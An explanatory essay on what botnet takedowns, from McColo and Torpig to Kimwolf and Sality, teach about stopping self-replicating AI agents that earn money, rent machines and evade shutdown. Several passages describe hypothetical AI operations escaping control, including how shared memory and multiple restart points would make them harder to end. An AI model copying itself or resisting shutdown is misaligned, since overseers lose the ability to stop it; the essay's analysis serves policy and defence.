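# What botnet takedowns teach about AI operations that are hard to stop

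## Botnets, takedowns and the question they raise about AI

A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls without their owners' consent. The person or group in control, called the operator, uses the machines to make money or cause damage, for example by sending spam, stealing passwords or flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Police forces and technology companies have spent about two decades learning to shut botnets down through coordinated actions called takedowns. Some botnets disappeared, but others, including Emotet and Qakbot, came back.

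Researchers have begun to describe AI systems that could earn money, rent computers and copy themselves onto those computers without a human sponsor. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that no complete system of this kind existed as of April, but argued that one was possible in the near term. If such a system did harm, somebody would have to stop it, and most of the practical knowledge about stopping unwanted software that runs on thousands of machines comes from fighting botnets.

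### A simple botnet

In a botnet of 10,000 home computers, one might be a laptop whose owner opened a malicious email attachment last spring. The attachment installed a small program, and the owner has noticed nothing since. This is typical. According to *Botnet*, an explainer from IEEE, the professional association for electrical engineers, each infected machine (a "bot") keeps working normally for its owner while it executes the operator's commands.

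The program on the laptop does little until it receives instructions. These arrive through the command channel, which security specialists call command and control, or C2. In the imagined network, the program looks up a domain name, the readable kind of address that a website has, several times a day. The operator registered this domain name under a false identity. The internet's directory system translates it into the numerical address of a server, which the operator rents by the month from a hosting company. The laptop connects to the server, collects any waiting instruction and carries it out.

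Some of those instructions deliver a payload, the part of the software that makes money. It might send spam for a fee or open the laptop to other criminals. *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*, from the trade outlet ITPro, describes a case of the latter. According to Europol, the European Union's police agency, an operator with the alias Superstar ran a "pay-per-install" service, in which customers paid for access to victims' machines and put their own malware on them. Some wanted to record keystrokes or watch through webcams, and others wanted to install ransomware or mine cryptocurrency. The police seized Superstar's customer database and used it to find the customers.

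Almost every part of the imagined network depends on somebody other than the operator. The company that registered the domain can suspend it, and the hosting company can disconnect the server. A chokepoint is a component that an operation needs and that someone else can withdraw. If the domain is suspended and nothing else changes, all 10,000 laptops remain infected, but the botnet stops working because they no longer receive orders. If the operator had prepared a second domain in advance, the same suspension might delay the operator by only an afternoon.

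Real botnets can have this shape at a far larger scale. In June 2026, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) announced that it and the police had taken a botnet of at least 17 million devices offline by acting against 200 servers. That is at least 85,000 devices per server.

Other botnets have no such centre. The malware Sality had been infecting computers since 2003, and its machines passed commands directly to one another in a peer-to-peer network. *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, a US Department of Justice press release from around the start of September 2026, shows how much harder it was to disrupt. American agencies seized domains in the United States, while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains hosted in Europe. The security company CrowdStrike worked with the authorities to run a sinkhole operation, in which defenders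 redirect infected machines to their own servers so that the machines no longer report to the operator. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation then began working with internet providers to find the infected computers and help notify the victims.

### AI agents, weights and instances

The AI models behind chatbots are large networks of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, which are numbers called weights (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). When training ends, the developer has a file of these weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights usually stay fixed after deployment (*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026), so one conversation doesn't change the weights that another relies on. A company can therefore load the same file onto many machines and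 serve a different user from each. Each running copy is called an instance. A popular service starts more instances when demand rises and switches some off when it falls.

An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it act. Bengio and colleagues describe this software as tools, such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and the code that connects them to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to use these to make plans, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and affect its surroundings by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. Copying an agent therefore requires the connecting code and any accounts, passwords and memories it needs to continue where it left off, as well as the model's weights.

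Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and let customers use the model through an interface, so an agent built on it depends on the developer's continued service. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

### Telling forbidden copies from an ordinary service

Several proposals would forbid AI systems to copy themselves. An early one, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, came in 2024 from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and Western countries. It would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers both making exact copies and creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

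Ordinary services make copies all day, which can make an AI agent's self-replication hard to spot. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. In one of its test scenarios, agents must balance the load on an AI service by spreading users' requests so that no machine has too many. Commercial cloud software already does this job, and it starts new instances without waiting for a person to approve each one. An engineer watching the data centre may not be able to tell whether an agent is adding an instance to serve a queue of customers or to outlast its owner.

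A rule could depend on whether the system has permission to run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, acquire computing power, evade shutdown and keep running without authorisation from anyone they act for. Permission is a good test when the person who launched the system wanted it to end. It is a weaker test when a developer deliberately releases a system and leaves it running, because the developer has approved everything in advance and there may still be nobody who can switch it off. Qu and colleagues expect that some developers would release systems this way for profit and others as an open-ended experiment.

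Qu and colleagues distinguish reproduction, in which each new instance can earn money, adapt and reproduce independently, from "mere scaling". The difference seems real, but to tell them apart an inspector would have to know what every copy can do, and much of that is invisible from outside.

Another answer is to ask whether anyone could stop the operation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work on AI and cryptocurrency, defines a class of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" by the fact that nobody can shut them down, and sets no minimum number of copies. Legislators have moved in a similar direction. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to suspend them or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence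 Act Release Summary* from Sen. Sanders's office lists subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous capabilities to remove. Stated exactly, the claim behind this answer is:

*The mark of a dangerous self-sustaining AI operation is its resilience to being stopped, not the number of copies it runs.*

A self-sustaining AI operation here means an AI system that obtains the computing power, money and access it needs to keep running without a human sponsor. The claim is that an operation's resilience indicates how dangerous it is, and that its number of copies does not. Either part could be wrong even if the other is right.

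Qu and colleagues offer some support for setting the number aside. They argue that a few systems which are hard to stop could matter out of proportion to their number, and they cite early malware and botnets as things that looked marginal at first and had lasting effects. They also give a condition for an operation to survive attack, which compares two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which the operation brings new working instances online, and the right side is the rate at which other people take instances down. The inequality does not include the number of instances already running. An operation with 50 instances that adds ten a day and loses six will grow, while a commercial service with 100,000 instances fails the condition as soon as its owner decides to close it. However, the inequality describes steady gains and losses, and takedowns often remove many instances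 at once. Defenders who found all 50 instances could remove them in one morning, before the rate of replacement made any difference, so starting with more instances may make an operation somewhat safer.

The claim that more resilient systems are more dangerous is also open to doubt. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, discusses systems that can acquire computing power, copy themselves and adapt to shutdown attempts. It says some of these might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. Its concern is with systems that are catastrophically dangerous for other reasons and are also extraordinarily difficult to shut down. On that view, resilience makes a danger harder to end but does not show that a system is dangerous.

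### Four meanings of "hard to stop"

People use "hard to stop" for several properties that can come apart:

- Persistence means that an operation is still running after a given time, whether or not anyone has tried to stop it.
- Structural resilience means that it keeps working while someone removes parts of it, owing to how it is built.
- Recovery means that its function returns after a takedown, and the measure is how much returns and how soon.
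- Adaptation means that it changes in response to an attack, so that the same attack would work less well next time.

The imagined botnet could persist for five years if nobody reported it, even with one domain name and no structural resilience. If the operator lost the domain, registered another and infected new laptops with the same program, the botnet would have recovered without adapting. Rebuilding it as a peer-to-peer network, so that it didn't depend on any single domain, would be adaptation. Qu and colleagues use "persistence" more broadly, for a system that can move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down. This definition combines persistence with structural resilience, and it includes a system that one company could not stop but several companies and a court could.

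### Why botnets are the nearest precedent

Botnets run on many machines, often in many countries, against the wishes of the machines' owners. Many spread from computer to computer without a person directing each step. Other durable systems share only some of these traits. The computers that run Bitcoin belong to people who want it to run. The Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread through thousands of computers in 1988, had nobody maintaining it, so nobody fought back against the administrators who removed it. Defenders have repeatedly attacked botnets, and the operators have repeatedly responded, all in public view.

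An AI operation that earned its own money would be less like a botnet, because it could rent its machines and pay on time, as Qu and colleagues envisage. The hosting company would be a willing supplier, at least until it learned what its customer was, whereas the owner of an infected laptop never agreed to let a botnet use it.

The most obvious difference, though, is that a botnet has a human operator. In the imagined network, a person registers the domain, pays the hosting bill, sells access to the laptops and decides whether to start again after a takedown. Police can arrest that person. A self-sustaining AI operation would have to do all of this itself, and there might be nobody whose arrest would end it.

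## Copy count: what the number of machines or instances measures

Copy count is the number of infected machines in a botnet, or of running instances of an AI system. Published figures for the same botnet can differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on how long people counted and what they treated as one machine.

### Addresses and machines

Defenders can rarely inspect the infected machines. They see connections arriving at a server, each from an IP address, the number that tells other computers where to send a reply. Addresses are easy to count, but they don't match machines one to one. Many internet providers periodically change a home's address, so a single laptop can be counted many times. The count can also be too low, because all the computers behind one router can share an address.

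The botnet Torpig, which stole bank and card details, allowed an unusually clean comparison between the number of IP addresses and the number of infected machines. In January 2009, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara registered domain names that Torpig's machines were about to contact and ran a sinkhole there for ten days. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) explains that each machine sent an identifier, computed mostly from its hard disk, that stayed the same when its IP address changed. About 2,000 identifiers seemed to belong to more than one machine, so the researchers also compared details such as the operating system version. After subtracting 114 visitors that looked like other people studying the botnet, they counted 182,800 infected machines. The same server had logged 1,247,642 IP addresses, nearly seven per machine.

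The size of the error depended on the internet provider. One machine changed address 694 times in the ten days. Germany seemed to have twice as many infections as the United States when counted by address (325,816 against 158,209), but fewer than half as many when counted by machine (24,413 against 54,627). Address sharing had the reverse effect in some places, with 9,336 machines on private networks appearing behind only 2,753 addresses.

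The gap between the number of addresses and the number of machines also depended on how long the count ran. Within a single hour, the two numbers differed by only 1.3% on average, because few machines changed address that quickly. Over the ten days, new addresses kept appearing at a steady rate, but more than three quarters of the machines had appeared in the first 48 hours. An address count therefore keeps rising even when few new machines are appearing.

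Even if every infected machine could be identified perfectly, there would still be two ways to measure a botnet's size. Stone-Gross and colleagues used "footprint" for the total number of machines compromised over time and "live population" for the number in contact with the control server at the same time. Torpig's footprint over the ten days was 182,800 machines. Its live population averaged 48,532, and rose and fell as people in Europe and the United States switched their computers on and off.

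### Three sizes for Sality, and several for Kimwolf

Sality, the peer-to-peer botnet that authorities disrupted in August 2026, has at least three published sizes. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) reports that Europol linked more than 11 million unique addresses to the botnet and said its operator had access to as many as one million infected machines at its peak. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* cites CrowdStrike's figure of more than 15,000 machines receiving malicious software through the network just before the operation.

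The largest figure is over 700 times the smallest, but all three could be correct. The 11 million covers more than two decades of changing addresses and replaced computers, while the 15,000 is closer to a count of live infections. CircleID warned that the two larger figures describe historical reach, but CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* reported the 11 million addresses as 11 million infected devices. The smallest figure is also uncertain. Days after the operation, Smith's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* cited a CrowdStrike figure of more than 33,000 infected machines. CrowdStrike may have updated its count, or the two numbers may refer to different things.

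Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of Android television boxes, is harder to measure because its operators were fighting back during the count. At the start of December 2025, XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, took over one of its control domains. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports 1,829,977 active addresses on December 4 and a cumulative total of more than 3.66 million. The operators then gave their machines new control servers, and the daily number that XLab could see fell to about 200,000. Most of the boxes had probably stopped reporting to XLab, since it is very unlikely that owners had cleaned more than a million of them in the meantime.

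The peak was also unusual because other organisations took down some of Kimwolf's remaining control domains on December 4, so machines that would normally have gone to those domains tried the one XLab held. XLab still put the true number of infected devices above 1.8 million, since its domain served only part of the botnet and many boxes were switched off at any moment. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by the security firm Synthient, gives a similar estimate of about two million devices, alongside roughly 12 million addresses a week. That is about six addresses per device, close to the ratio for Torpig 16 years earlier.

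Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar equipment. Cloudflare, which shields websites from floods of traffic, put Aisuru at about 500,000 infected machines in *Aisuru botnet* (2025), but Yoachimik and Pacheco estimated one to four million in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*. Cloudflare's early analysis found that 74% of the attacking addresses were active for two days or less, which makes it hard to tell new machines from old ones with new addresses.

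### What size predicts

Despite these problems, size is a useful guide to some things, most clearly how much traffic a botnet can send. A flooding attack combines the bandwidth of many machines, and the largest publicly disclosed one reached 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) per second in late 2025. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare mitigates record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack in Q4 2025* links the attack to Aisuru and Kimwolf together. If two million devices shared the traffic equally, each would send about 16 megabits per second, which many home connections can supply.

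The capacity of each machine also matters. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that the home connections in Torpig could together send about 17 gigabits (billion bits) per second, assuming 0.435 megabits per second for each. The 2025 record was about 1,800 times larger, but Kimwolf had only about 11 times as many machines as Torpig. Much of the difference comes from faster home connections.

A botnet's size is a poorer guide to how often its operator will attack. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had compromised more than three million devices. The US government counted more than 200,000 attack commands for Aisuru and more than 25,000 for Kimwolf (Krebs on Security, 2026). Aisuru was older, which accounts for some of the gap. According to XLab, Kimwolf's operators used their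 machines mainly to relay internet traffic and less often to attack.

A large botnet can also lose many machines and still be useful. If the owners of nine in ten Kimwolf devices threw them away, about 200,000 would remain, more than Torpig's entire footprint. New infections slow the cleanup further. Torpig gained an estimated 49,294 machines during the ten days, so it would have kept growing even if a campaign had cleaned 4,000 a day.

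Size also affects the work left after a takedown, when somebody has to find the owners of the machines that are still infected. The operator's own records can be better for this than a sinkhole. When the FBI acted against Qakbot in 2023, it obtained a database of more than 700,000 infections going back to 2019, and the Shadowserver Foundation passed parts of it to national response teams. Because addresses change, an internet provider has to work out which customer had an address at the time of the infection. The customer then has to work out which device was infected.

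### Size and the single seizure

A botnet's size is a poor guide to whether one seizure would end the operation, which is what someone planning a takedown most wants to know. Researchers took over Torpig by registering a few domains for $5 to $10 a year each, and they would have paid the same for a botnet ten times as large. They lost control because the operators used a second channel to the same machines, through a separate piece of malware called Mebroot, to send out a new version of Torpig that looked for different domains.

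Kimwolf changed in a similar way within about a week. Its control domains went down at least three times, and on December 12 its operators began publishing the location of their control server through the Ethereum Name Service, a directory kept on a blockchain. The companies that suspend ordinary domain names cannot suspend entries in that directory. Kimwolf was therefore harder to stop on December 12 than on December 4, even if it had gained no machines.

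A larger botnet can be easier to disrupt than a smaller one. The Dutch botnet of 17 million devices had central servers that the authorities could act against, while Sality, with perhaps 15,000 active machines, had none. Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, had four separate control channels. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how the company, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation disrupted all four at once in May 2026 to prevent the operators from using one to restore the others.

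These few well-known cases can't rule out some correlation between size and resilience. There may well be one, because a big botnet attracts more takedown attempts, which gives its operators more reason to prepare for them. But a defender who knew only the number of machines would have badly misjudged how hard several of these networks were to stop.

### What counts as one AI copy

The same gap is more extreme for AI. A company can switch off every instance of its commercial model, however many there are, but nobody can switch off even a single unsponsored copy until someone finds the hardware it runs on. The number of instances gives some indication of how much work a system can do in a day, as the number of machines does for a botnet's traffic, but not of who could stop that work.

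Counting instances is also difficult. One loaded copy of a model can answer many users at once, while a very large model may need several machines to run one copy. An agent that moved between rented machines could look like several agents, just as a laptop infected with Torpig could look like several bots when its IP address kept changing. Fifty agents working through one account could look like a single customer.

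A deeper problem is deciding what to count. Suppose an operation consists of 40 agents pursuing one goal on five rented machines. Thirty of them use one open-weight model and ten use another, and all 40 read from and write to one shared memory. The operation could reasonably have any of four copy counts:

| Unit | Count | What the count helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at work | 40 | How much the operation can do at once |
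| Rented machines | 5 | How many machines hosting companies would have to disconnect |
| Sets of weights | 2 | How many models investigators would have to study |
| Shared memories | 1 | How many deletions would make every agent lose its place |

Shared weights are a weak reason to treat agents as one thing. Thousands of unrelated people may run the same open-weight model, and stopping one person's agent has no effect on the rest. But agents with identical weights are likely to respond in similar ways, so a method that stops one may be worth trying on the others.

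Shared memory ties agents together much more closely. If one of the 40 stops, another can read its notes and continue the job, so losing one agent has little effect on the operation. But if the memory exists in only one place, deleting it would disrupt all 40. Agents that shared a goal but had no contact with one another would duplicate work and could not take over one another's tasks, though no single deletion would affect them all.

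A file of weights stored on a disk is not a running instance, so the copy count can be zero while everything needed to restart the operation still exists. A person, or a program still running somewhere, would have to restart it. A sleeping laptop in a botnet similarly drops out of the live population and comes back later, but an ordinary infected laptop holds only the malware and could not rebuild the botnet's control servers.

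The number of places from which the whole operation could restart would therefore be more useful to someone trying to end an AI operation. Each place would need a full set of the agent's parts, from a model to the passwords needed to pay for new machines. If all five rented machines held such a set and could start the others, defenders would have to reach all five. If only one did, seizing it and disconnecting the other four would end the operation, whether it was running 40 agents or 4,000. An outsider could not find this number by counting connections, because it depends on how the operation is built.

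## How a takedown works: domains, servers, hosting providers and warrants

To stop the imagined botnet of 10,000 laptops, defenders could go after its domain name, its server, the network that carries traffic to the server, the laptops or the operator. Each option requires help from different people and leaves different parts of the operation intact, so most large takedowns go after several of these targets.

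### Domain names and sinkholes

A domain name usually involves two companies. A registrar sells the name to a customer, and a registry keeps the master list of all names with the same ending, such as .com. Either can suspend the name, but this doesn't remove the server or the infections.

A registry can also transfer the domain to the defenders, who direct it to a sinkhole and can use the addresses the sinkhole records to look for the infected machines' owners. In May 2025, Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that stole passwords, and redirected more than 1,300 to sinkholes, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. A sinkhole does not remove the malware, so somebody has to keep it running, and keep the domains registered, for as long as infected machines continue to contact them.

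Some malware can also generate new domains for itself. Necurs, a botnet that had infected more than nine million computers, did this with a formula. Microsoft worked out the formula and, in an operation across 35 countries in March 2020, blocked more than six million domains that the infected machines would later have tried.

### Servers and the carriers that reach them

Police can seize the control server, usually with help from the company that hosts it. In 2011, US marshals raided data centres to seize the control hardware of the Rustock and Coreflood botnets, according to iTnews' *Offensive action against botnets*. Today the server is often virtual, a rented share of a larger machine that works like a separate computer. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* reports that in March 2026 the authorities tried to seize Kimwolf's virtual servers at the American cloud company DigitalOcean.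 A seized server may hold valuable evidence, such as the customer database that led police to Superstar's clients. But the infected machines keep trying to connect, and the operator can regain control of them by renting a replacement server if they have some way to find it.

The carriers that connect hosting companies to the rest of the internet can block traffic to a server without the hosting company's help. A carrier does this by setting its routers to discard all traffic to the server's address, which engineers call null-routing. The server keeps running, but machines whose traffic crosses that carrier's network can't reach it.

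Lumen (2026), a large American carrier, reported doing this to more than 550 servers linked to Aisuru and Kimwolf in about four months from early October 2025, or four to five a day. The operators usually had a replacement running within hours, sometimes minutes, and then made the infected machines download new malware. The Hacker News (2026) reported that after one null route in October, the control domain moved to another address at the same hosting company. Kimwolf grew from about 800,000 machines in mid-October to roughly two million by the turn of the year.

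Qu and colleagues' comparison of two rates fits this contest well. Lumen removed servers steadily, and the operators replaced them about as fast. Lumen argues that the effort was still worthwhile because each loss used up the operators' time and resources. This is plausible but hard to check, since nobody knows how large Kimwolf would have grown otherwise. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers* reports that the operators put a profane message to Lumen into their attack traffic.

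### McColo and the hosting companies that ignore complaints

A hosting company can end a botnet's service in minutes by closing the customer's account. Some companies don't respond to complaints, so defenders have to find somebody with power over them.

The best-documented case is McColo, which ran servers in San Jose, California. Its customers included fake pharmacies and the people who controlled several of the largest spam botnets. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus and others had warned about McColo for years (Spamhaus, *Another one bytes the dust*). McColo reached the internet through two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that in November 2008 the Washington Post showed both carriers what it had found about McColo's customers, and both withdrew their services. On November 11, six major botnets lost contact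 with their control servers.

Spam fell almost at once, though estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%. Much of the disagreement arose because people measured spam at different points. Many mail systems refuse connections from known infected machines before their filters examine any message. A company that counted only the messages reaching its filters had therefore never seen most botnet spam, and noticed little change. Spamhaus counted attempted deliveries and found a fall of about 60%. Clayton studied the incoming mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers over seven weeks and confirmed the drop. Before the disconnection, the provider had rejected as many as 900,000 messages on some days because they were sent to addresses that didn't exist. Afterwards, it rejected only about 50,000 a day for that reason.

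The computers were still infected, and the security company FireEye saw more than 450,000 of them trying to reach servers that were now offline, eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* reported. On November 15, a reseller connected McColo to the network of another carrier, Telia. The botnets sent spam again for a few hours, until Telia cancelled the connection.

Most of the operators then found other hosts. Two weeks after the shutdown, one security company put spam at less than half its former level and another put it at about two thirds, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008). eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* quoted a researcher saying that Rustock and Asprox had new control servers and that a third botnet, Mega-D, was growing again. Srizbi, which had once sent half of all spam, was defunct, and the researcher predicted that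 spam would not return to its old level without it.

That prediction failed within four months. By the second half of March 2009, spam had returned to its volume before the shutdown, according to measurements by Google's spam-filtering division (Hines 2009, *Google*). Cutting off McColo may have finished Srizbi, but other botnets replaced the spam it had been sending. A takedown can therefore eliminate a botnet while the harm returns, so anyone judging a takedown has to decide which of the two to measure.

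Many of McColo's control servers had moved there from Intercage, another American host that had lost its connections a few weeks earlier, and Spamhaus saw some functions already moving to Russia. Each disconnection pushed the remaining operators towards hosts that American journalists and carriers had less influence over.

### Cleaning the machines, arresting the operator

All the methods so far leave the malware in place. Defenders who capture the command channel can use it to tell the infected machines to remove the malware, as police did in different ways against Emotet and Qakbot. The FBI did this to the KV botnet, a network of old home and office routers that hackers working for China used to hide their traffic. *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (Edgar, 2024) describes how agents used the malware's own protocol to identify infected routers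 and then ordered it to delete itself. They cleaned only routers in the United States, although the botnet was worldwide. The manufacturers had stopped issuing security updates for these models, so the weakness that let the malware in was still there.

Defenders can sometimes disable a botnet by cleaning only a few machines. In Cyclops Blink, a botnet that US prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence, a small number of infected devices passed orders to thousands of others. The FBI removed the malware from that small group and cut off the rest without accessing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024).

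Defenders can instead tell the owners and let them clean their own machines. In the Coreflood case, the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected computers, and the providers sent their customers warnings and removal tools. The number of infected machines in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. Edgar treats the remainder as evidence of the limits of voluntary clean-up, but the fall is a good result for a method that requires no access to anyone's computer. Results depend on what recipients do with the warning. In a presentation for Europol, Louca said that botnets survive takedowns partly because organisations handle such reports in widely varying ways.

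An arrest removes the person who would rebuild the botnet, but it requires police in the country where the suspect lives. Many operators choose countries that are unlikely to prosecute or extradite them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives this as one reason Western police have turned to disrupting networks directly. The actions against Kimwolf and related botnets in March 2026 were unusual because the suspects lived where police could reach them. Krebs on Security reported that the suspects included a 22-year-old man in Canada and a 15-year-old in Germany.

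An arrest leaves behind infected machines that somebody else can take over. After authorities seized a botnet called Rapper Bot and arrested its alleged leader in August 2025, many of its machines became part of another botnet, Aisuru. A Lumen engineer told CyberScoop that the seizure had helped Aisuru and the Kimwolf botnet reach full strength.

Freezing the operator's money makes it harder to pay for rebuilding. In March 2026, authorities acted against a service that rented out internet connections through 369,000 hijacked routers and other devices. US authorities froze about €3.5 million in cryptocurrency, which was large compared with the €5 million or more that the service's payment platform had taken from customers (Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026)).

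| Method | What it removes | Who must cooperate | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a domain | The name that leads machines to the server | Registrar or registry | The server, the infections and any spare domains |
| Sinkholing | The operator's contact with the machines | Registry, and someone to run the sinkhole | The infections |
| Seizing a server | One control server and its data | Police and the hosting company | The infections, and an operator who can rent another server |
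| Ending hosting | All the servers a customer has with that host | The hosting company, or its carriers | The infections and any backups elsewhere |
| Null-routing | Access to a server across one network | The carrier | A running server, and routes through other carriers |
| Removal command | Malware on machines that receive the command | Whoever controls the captured channel, usually with a court's approval | The original weakness, and machines outside the court's reach |
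| Notifying victims | Infections, one owner at a time | Internet providers and owners | Machines whose owners do nothing |
| Arrest | A person who could rebuild | Police where the suspect lives | The infections, accomplices and rivals |
| Freezing funds | Money for rebuilding | Courts, and whoever holds the money | Every technical part of the botnet |

### Warrants and lawsuits

In the United States, police generally need a warrant to seize a server or search a computer. A judge grants one on probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the property is connected to a crime and that police will find it where they plan to look. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure determines which judge they must ask.

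Until December 2016, a judge could usually approve searches only within one of the country's 94 judicial districts. Investigators who wanted to search infected computers nationwide would have had to file identical applications in all 94 at once, which the Justice Department's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”* described as impractical or even impossible. The 2016 amendment allows a single judge to approve remote searches in a hacking investigation if the damaged computers are in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but a judge can let them delay the notice, normally for up to 30 days. In the KV case, prosecutors obtained permission to delay it for up to 60 days.

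Prosecutors can also act without searching victims' machines. In 2018, they used forfeiture law, which covers property connected with a crime, to seize a domain that controlled a botnet. In 2014, they used criminal law to seize servers that controlled Gameover Zeus, a botnet that stole bank details, and obtained a civil court order requiring domain registries to redirect the infected machines to a substitute server.

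Companies cannot obtain search warrants, so they sue. Microsoft's case against the people behind the Amadey and StealC malware shows how quickly a lawsuit can work. In the filings, collected in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the company sought control of the domains or their suspension. It filed a sealed complaint in Florida against five unknown defendants on June 10, 2026, and the court issued a temporary restraining order the next day. Microsoft asked the court to unseal the case on June 23 and then published a notice giving the defendants 21 days to respond. The court issued a preliminary injunction on July 7.

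Such suits combine claims under laws against computer fraud, racketeering, trademark infringement and interference with property. In some, a monitor supervises the case for years so that Microsoft can act against new domains as the operator sets them up. In a case against a Chinese espionage group, a monitor served from December 2021 until June 2025.

### Acting in many countries on one day

An American court order has no direct force over a hosting company in Romania. In its case against RedVDS, which rented out virtual computers to fraudsters, Microsoft went to a British court because a British provider hosted RedVDS's servers, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*. Governments normally use mutual legal assistance, in which one country formally asks another to gather evidence or seize property. The Justice Department lists delays in this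 process among the main obstacles to botnet investigations. In most of the European Union, a judicial authority can use a faster instrument, the European Investigation Order, to have investigative measures carried out in another member state.

Two EU agencies help national authorities work together. Eurojust brings prosecutors and judges together to plan, passes on their legal requests and tries to ensure that evidence from one country will be admissible in another. Europol helps the police with work such as tracing cryptocurrency and analysing malware, and it runs a command post on the day of an operation. National authorities make the seizures and arrests.

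Eurojust had the investigation orders ready before the operation against the network of 369,000 hijacked devices began. On March 11, 2026, authorities took down 24 servers in seven countries and seized 34 domains. If authorities had gone country by country, the network's operators could have used any surviving server to direct the devices to a new one. Torpig's operators escaped a sinkhole in much this way, and the simultaneous action against Glassworm was meant to prevent that kind of escape.

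If defenders remove every control point at once, the operators have no way to send new instructions and may have to start infecting machines again from scratch. Lumen's null routes left Kimwolf's operators with working servers from which to rebuild, so the outcome depended on how quickly they could replace the blocked ones.

Finding every control point is the main difficulty. In October 2020, Microsoft obtained an American court order against the servers of Trickbot, a botnet that spread ransomware. Security experts told Fortune (2020) that too many of the servers were in countries that would not cooperate and that the operators had a decentralised fallback. Planning a takedown often takes months, during which the botnet continues to do harm.

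The March 2026 operation against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets needed a particularly wide coalition. American investigators seized domains and servers. In *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the Justice Department thanked 20 companies and other organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Lumen and PayPal, for their help.

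### Objections and replies

Many critics object to the government altering computers that belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Before the 2016 amendment took effect, the civil-liberties group CDT (2016) argued that the change violated the constitutional requirement that a warrant specifically describe the place to be searched. CDT also warned that remote searches could reach computers abroad and bypass mutual legal assistance. Edgar, a former US government privacy official, accepts that the clean-ups so far have been beneficial. But he worries that a single judge, after hearing only from prosecutors, can authorise the deletion of code from devices across the country, and that a future government could apply the same legal theory to file-sharing or encryption software.

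Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, replied that the amendment created no new power to search and only settled which court could hear the application (Caldwell, in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*). This describes the rule correctly but understates its effect. By the department's own account, nationwide warrants had been close to impossible before, so the amendment expanded what investigators could do in practice.

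Others have argued that some clean-ups may not count as searches or seizures. *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment* (Zeitlin, 2015) concluded that the government could do more through captured malware than it had yet tried without conducting a search or seizure. If so, the constitutional objection is weaker, but the owners of infected devices may also have less protection than the warrant process gives them now. Investigators can still limit the intrusion. The Cyclops Blink warrant did not allow the FBI to view the owners' files, and Edgar proposes a dedicated law that would set limits like this, give the court independent technical advice and require an audit after each operation.

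Takedowns can also cut off innocent customers. In June 2014, Microsoft obtained a court order transferring 23 domains from No-IP, a service that gives a home computer a fixed name even when its address changes. Criminals had used some of the names on those domains to control malware. According to the digital-rights group EFF, neither No-IP's owner nor its users had any warning. No-IP said nearly five million names and 1.8 million customers went offline. Microsoft began returning the domains two days later. In the settlement, it said No-IP's owner had not knowingly been involved with the malware.

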